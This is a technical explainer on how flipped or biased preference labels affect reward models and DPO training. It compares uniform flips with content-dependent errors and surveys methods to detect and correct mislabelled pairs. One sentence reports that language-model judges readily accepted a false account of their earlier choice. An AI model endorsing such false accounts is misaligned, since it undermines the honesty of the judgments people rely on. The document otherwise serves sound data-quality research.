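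That agrees with Wu's detection rate of 64% (16 of 25 comparisons) at 10% flips. The rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the test finds a difference between two models both trained without flips. McNemar's test checks whether two particular models differ in accuracy, and random seeds alone can make them differ. If accuracy varies between seeds by 0.4 points, the low end of what Eisenstein and colleagues found on helpfulness data, about a fifth of comparisons between models trained without flips would exceed the 0.7-point threshold. Eisenstein's models also differed in pretraining, so the fraction may be lower in Wu's setup.

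Training several models on each dataset separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the seed. Wu used a test from Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, who designed it for questions such as whether football teams' relative strength changes between seasons. For each test pair, let X be the number of the five unflipped models that rank it correctly and Y the number of the five others that do. With five models on each side, the pair contributes

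(X(X − 1) + Y(Y − 1))/8 − XY/5.

A pair contributes 0 to the total if all ten models rank it correctly, and 2.5 if all five models trained on unflipped labels get it right and all five trained on flipped labels get it wrong. If both groups have the same chance of ranking a pair correctly, its contribution averages zero, so ordinary variation between seeds does not push the total up. Wu's total was 97.3 at 10% flips, 615.6 at 30% and 1,988.9 at 50%, all significant at the 1% level.

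Rastogi and colleagues test significance by shuffling the results between the two groups many times and counting how often a shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. They shuffle each pair separately, which treats the pairs as independent. Rankings by one reward model are not independent, since a model that happens to favour long answers does so on thousands of pairs, and this can make the p-value too low. Shuffling whole models would be safer, but ten models can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the p-value could not go below 0.8%. Wu used 10,000 shuffles, which suggests pair-by-pair shuffling. The result at 10% flips is therefore less certain than it looks, but the totals at higher flip rates are so much larger that those results probably hold.

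Rastogi and colleagues also prove that no test of this general kind can work reliably with only one result per pair from each side. A single disagreement between two models could come from the labels or from the seed. McNemar's test needs only one model on each side because it checks only whether overall accuracy differs, so it would miss a change that switched equal numbers of pairs from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

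| Method | Models to train | Unflipped training data needed | Result at 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | No | 0.9-point drop, invisible without a reference |
| McNemar's test | 2 | Yes | Significant in 64% of comparisons |
| Test over several seeds | 10 | Yes | Significant |

Accuracy and McNemar's test also need test labels that nobody has flipped, because flipped ones shrink the measured difference between models. The test over several seeds needs no test labels, because reversing a pair's label doesn't change its contribution. It only needs a count of how many models in each group score a given response higher than the other, so it can show that two groups of models rank pairs differently, but not which group ranks them better. McNemar's test uses only which test pairs each model gets right, and it detected 20% flips every time, even though Wu concludes that the damage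 is present in the margins but invisible to pairwise accuracy. Developers usually lack the reference model, and margins don't help without one, because a small average margin could also come from a low learning rate or from pairs that are hard to tell apart.

A developer with a trusted version of the whole dataset would train on it, so the comparison is more useful when labels arrive in batches. For example, a developer could compare a batch from a new team of annotators with an equally large batch of similar prompts labeled by a trusted team.

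### Finding the flipped pairs

A trained model can also help identify individual labels that may be wrong, without any unflipped training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* averages each training pair's margin over its ten reward models and treats most labels in the lowest 10% as incorrect. Reversing or softening those labels reduced the harm they did. The two responses in pairs ranked 30–40% from the bottom were almost equally good, so there was little to correct.

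How well reward models can identify flipped labels depends on their accuracy. At a 30% flip rate, DeBERTa ranks about 63% of HH-RLHF test pairs in line with their original labels. If it does equally well on training pairs it has not memorized, it contradicts 63% of the flipped labels and 37% of the others. Only 42% of the contradicted labels would then be flipped, compared with 30% of all labels, so reversing them all would corrupt more labels than it corrected. With a model that is 90% accurate, 79% of the contradicted labels would be flipped. Restricting the search to the most negative margins should raise these percentages, but flips also shrink those margins, so fewer pairs stand out.

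## How uniform flips differ from other labelling errors

In most of the experiments described so far, the wrong labels were chosen at random, but people's mistakes depend on what they are reading. When errors are unrelated to content, correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every kind of pair, so the original ranking is preserved. Errors that depend on content can outnumber the correct labels in one kind of pair. A reward model trained on those labels learns a wrong rule, and more data of the same kind reinforces it.

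Uniform flips give every pair the same error rate. Pan and colleagues instead use an error probability that varies by input. They note that the wrong labels dominate the gradient where that probability is high.

### A reversed preference in a dataset with 20% wrong labels

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and 200 of them compare a short, correct answer with a long, padded one. Annotators wrongly choose the padded answer in 120 of those 200 pairs but make only 80 mistakes in the other 800, so 200 labels, or 20%, are wrong overall.

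The earlier formula for flips still applies to each kind of pair if p is the error rate for that kind. Errors multiply the better response's lead over 50% by (1 − 2p), which is 0.8 for the ordinary pairs and −0.2 for the padded ones. The negative factor reverses the preference in the padded pairs.

| Kind of pair | Share wrong | Best margin for the better response | Best margin with 20% uniform flips |
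|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct against long and padded | 60% | −0.41 | 1.39 |
| All others | 10% | 2.20 | 1.39 |

If labelling errors make the majority label wrong for kinds of pair that make up 20% of the data, a model that follows the majority label ranks only the other 80% of pairs correctly, even with unlimited data. If 20% of labels were instead flipped uniformly at random, the majority label would be right for every kind of pair, and the model would rank all of them correctly.

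Held-out accuracy can miss this bias because the test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels. The biased model agrees with 90% of the labels on ordinary pairs and 60% on padded ones, so it scores 84% overall. A perfect model agrees with 90% and 40% respectively, so it scores lower, at 80%.

The reversal happens only if the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart. A model that could not detect padding would treat all 1,000 labels as one group, and most of them are right. Length is easy to detect, but annotators' other habits may be harder to detect. A larger model could therefore tolerate uniform flips better than a small one and still reproduce annotators' mistakes more closely, though this is conjecture.

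### Errors that grow as the responses get closer in quality

Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are almost equally good, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the model from annotators' biases. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true quality of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the better response wins with probability σ(quality gap). Annotators then choose the worse response 5% of the time when the gap is 3 and 40% of the time when it is 0.4. The error rate approaches 50% as the gap shrinks but never exceeds it, so annotators are never more likely to choose the worse response than the better one.

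That derivation assumes that the biases have no common direction, which would be false if annotators shared a taste for long answers. Suppose the short answer in the earlier example is better by 1.0, but every annotator gives long answers a bonus of 1.4. The short answer wins with probability σ(1.0 − 1.4), or 40%, so 60% of the labels are wrong, as in the example. Unlike personal biases that point in different directions, which produce mistakes on close calls, a shared bias can teach the model a wrong rule.

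To simulate noisier annotators, researchers often divide the quality gap by a temperature before drawing the label. Im and Li do this in their theory, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* does it in an experiment with DPO-based models, as a more realistic alternative to uniform flips. The table compares the two kinds of noise on an invented dataset with equal numbers of 60–40, 90–10 and 99–1 pairs. Both kinds raise the share of labels that go against the majority from 17% to about 26%.

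| Original split | Temperature doubled | 14% uniform flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 55–45 | 57–43 |
| 90–10 | 75–25 | 79–21 |
| 99–1 | 91–9 | 85–15 |

A higher temperature has little effect on the labels of the clearest pairs and a larger effect on the others. It should therefore reduce accuracy less than uniform flips do on a test of obvious comparisons, and possibly more on a test of close ones.

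A higher temperature also avoids one problem with uniform flips, because it divides every margin by the same number. The margins still add up, so a model with one score per response can match all of them. This kind of noise could not cause the reversal in the earlier four-response example, where uniform flips put B above A.

Im and Li prove nearly the same accuracy guarantee for uniform flips and for noise that depends on a pair's margin. Their clusters are apparently tight enough that most pairs have similar margins, and therefore similar error rates, so the margin-dependent noise is close to uniform. Preference datasets that mix obvious pairs with close ones may behave differently.

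The overall error rate can also overstate the harm. Moving a graded label by one step makes the grade wrong but seldom changes which response is preferred. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels this way, average RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label, compared with 84.3% for unaltered labels.

### Flips that follow features of the pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide something close to a flip-rate curve for errors that depend on content. In their model, an annotator first forms a true preference, and an outside factor such as distraction then flips the label with a probability that depends on the pair. The features they consider are the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the reward margin.

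For the experiments, the researchers built a randomly initialized function of such features and adjusted it until the chosen share of pairs scored above a threshold. They flipped all the pairs above the threshold and no others, so some kinds of pair had entirely reversed labels. They then trained Pythia-1B with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, and measured ranking accuracy as how often the model's implicit reward ranked unflipped test pairs correctly.

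One of their datasets, HH_Golden, has preferred responses that are easy to tell from the rejected ones. The middle column of the table shows the accuracy a model would have on this dataset if it learned to reverse exactly the flipped kinds of pair.

| Share flipped | HH_Golden, measured | HH_Golden, if the model learned the reversals | UltraFeedback, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 68.2% |
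| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% |

Accuracy fell by 15 points at 20% flips, although theory predicts a long plateau for uniform flips on a dataset this easy. The whole curve stays within five points of the middle column. The model seems to have learned most of the flipped labels as if they were real preferences.

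Xu and colleagues did not test uniform flips for comparison. The closest substitute is the three-billion-parameter Llama 3 baseline on UltraFeedback, which kept 76% of its above-chance accuracy at 20% uniform flips and 56% at 40%. Pythia kept 47% and 10% at the same rates when the flips depended on content. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the models, since Llama-3.1-8B still ranked 65.0% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly with the same kind of content-based flips at 40%.

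Flipping 10% of HH_Golden labels damaged Pythia's generated text more than its ranking accuracy. Its win rate against its own starting model fell from 87% to 34%, while its ranking accuracy was still 93.5%. The win rate measures the policy, so it doesn't belong on the accuracy curve.

Errors that depend on a pair's content are easier to correct than uniform flips, because no feature of a pair predicts a uniform flip. Xu and colleagues propose a method that estimates each pair's flip probability during training and reverses the training signal when the estimate is above 50%. With 40% of labels flipped, it reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden. The test favoured the method, however, because it used response length to look for errors and the simulated flips came from the same family of features. On UltraFeedback without added flips, the method beat ordinary DPO by 4.8 points. The original labels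 may contain content-dependent errors, or the method may simply train better.

### Wu's flips of low-margin and high-margin pairs

Wu also tested flips aimed at particular pairs in HH-RLHF. In the "hard swap" condition, Wu flipped the 30% of training pairs with the lowest margins, and in the "easy swap" condition, the 30% with the highest. The table gives the disagreement rate for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Test pairs ranked differently |
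|---|---|
| 30%, uniform | 20.4% |
| 30%, highest margins | 23% |
| 30%, lowest margins | 40% |
| 50%, uniform | 43.7% |

Flipping the labels on low-margin pairs removed nearly all of the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while flipping them on high-margin pairs left most of it intact. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from low-margin pairs. The accuracies are plotted, but their exact values are not given.

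This result is surprising because, judging by gradient weights, flipping clear pairs should do more harm than flipping near ties. When both labels are correct, a near tie has a weight of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for a clear pair with a lead of 2. But flipping the labels raises the clear pair's weight to 0.88 and leaves the near tie's at about 0.5.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. A model that learned only to reverse the low-margin pairs would change its ranking on about 30% of test pairs. Ordinary variation between runs could add to that, but mostly by changing the ranking of other close pairs, which would not destroy the signal. The two figures would be easier to understand if they were swapped between the groups, although nothing in the paper indicates a mix-up.

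### Near ties and wrong labels

*Secrets of RLHF, Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the labels of the weakest pairs in HH-RLHF improved accuracy, which appears to contradict Wu. The two studies probably define a weak pair differently.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* measures preference strength as the average reward margin over its ten models. A negative strength means that the models, on average, score the rejected response higher, so the pairs with the lowest strength are those whose labels disagree most with the models' scores. In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Near ties have strengths close to zero. In a pair with a strength of 0.003, a user asks for help with a running routine, and one response asks what kind of running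 the user likes while the other asks what kind of program.

The researchers sorted the training pairs by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. After the researchers reversed the labels in the weakest two tenths, models trained on them did about as well as models trained on ordinary data.

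Most of the weakest pairs were apparently mislabelled to begin with. GPT-4 agreed with the label on 16.4% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, compared with 54.4% for pairs near zero and 95.6% for the 500 strongest. Reversing the weakest labels therefore corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

Wu also defines the reward margin with a sign, but does not say which model supplied the scores or whether the targeted pairs were sorted by signed or absolute margin. DeBERTa contradicts about a third of the test labels, so if Wu sorted by signed margin using a model trained without flips, the lowest 30% of training pairs would mostly be ones whose labels the model contradicts. Flipping those labels would bring them closer to the model's ranking, so disagreement should have been low.

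Wu describes the low-margin pairs as ambiguous, which suggests that they were sorted by the size of the margin alone. By GPT-4's judgment, flipping such pairs would reduce the share of correct labels among them only from about 54% to 46%, which seems too small a change to destroy the signal. Wu's result is hard to explain under either definition, so it is weak evidence that errors on close calls are especially harmful. Repeating the experiment with a stated definition and reporting GPT-4's agreement for each group would resolve much of the uncertainty.

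Wu expects errors to concentrate in weak pairs because of a separate experiment that used a third definition of "weak". Language models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false account of their earlier choice when their preference was weak, which here meant that the judge had chosen the response the human annotator rejected, whatever the margin.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed up *Secrets of RLHF, Part II* with *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, which tested the reversal on a full dataset. They reversed the weakest tenth of HH-RLHF labels and trained Llama 2 (7B) on all the pairs. Accuracy stayed stable, whereas with the original labels it peaked after about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first epoch, and then dropped.

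The model trained without corrections had a higher peak than the model trained with them on the original validation labels, but not on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise. Similarly, in the padded-answer example, a model that shares the annotators' mistakes scores better on their labels.

Sorting pairs by reward model scores misses mistakes that the models have learned, such as a shared bias towards padded responses. Finding these mistakes requires a judge without that bias. GPT-4 may be such a judge. It agreed with human annotators 91% of the time in the follow-up's evaluations, but it could have similar biases.

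### What a uniform-flip curve says about human labels

Some real errors resemble uniform flips. An annotator may click the wrong button, or a script may swap two columns in some rows of a file. An annotator who guesses on a random fifth of the questions adds the equivalent of 10% flips. The accuracy curve applies directly to such errors, and Wu's 0.9-point loss at 10% flips is a reasonable estimate of their effect for a similar model and dataset.

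Annotators may not catch these slips themselves. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain some of their choices. In 200 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as their choice, and they noticed only 9% of the time. The experiment doesn't measure how often such swaps happen in practice, but it suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices would not reveal most of them.

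A software error can flip many labels without flipping them uniformly. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went undetected for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. If the bug affected some kinds of response more than others, the flip rate of nearly 50% would be a poor guide to its effect on reward models.

Slips cause only a minority of human disagreement about preferences. When Yeh and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF, nearly all the disagreement came from subjective questions or different standards. Disagreement of that kind depends on what the responses contain.

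A uniform-flip curve cannot measure how much the errors already in a dataset reduce accuracy. Added flips weaken both correct and mistaken preferences but do not reverse them. In the padded-answer example, annotators choose the worse response 60% of the time, and 30% uniform flips would reduce that only to 54%. A model with enough data would still learn the wrong rule, and an accuracy test using the annotators' own labels would still give it a higher score for doing so.

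The drop in accuracy at 10% random flips is not a reliable estimate of the drop from a 10% human error rate. The drop from human errors could be smaller if people err mainly on close calls, or much larger if they share a bias. A developer would learn more by estimating the error rate separately for each important kind of pair, such as pairs with a large difference in length. Relabelling 200 pairs of one kind gives an estimate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell a 60% error rate from one below half. The relabellers would need not to share the original annotators' bias, because otherwise they would confirm the wrong labels.
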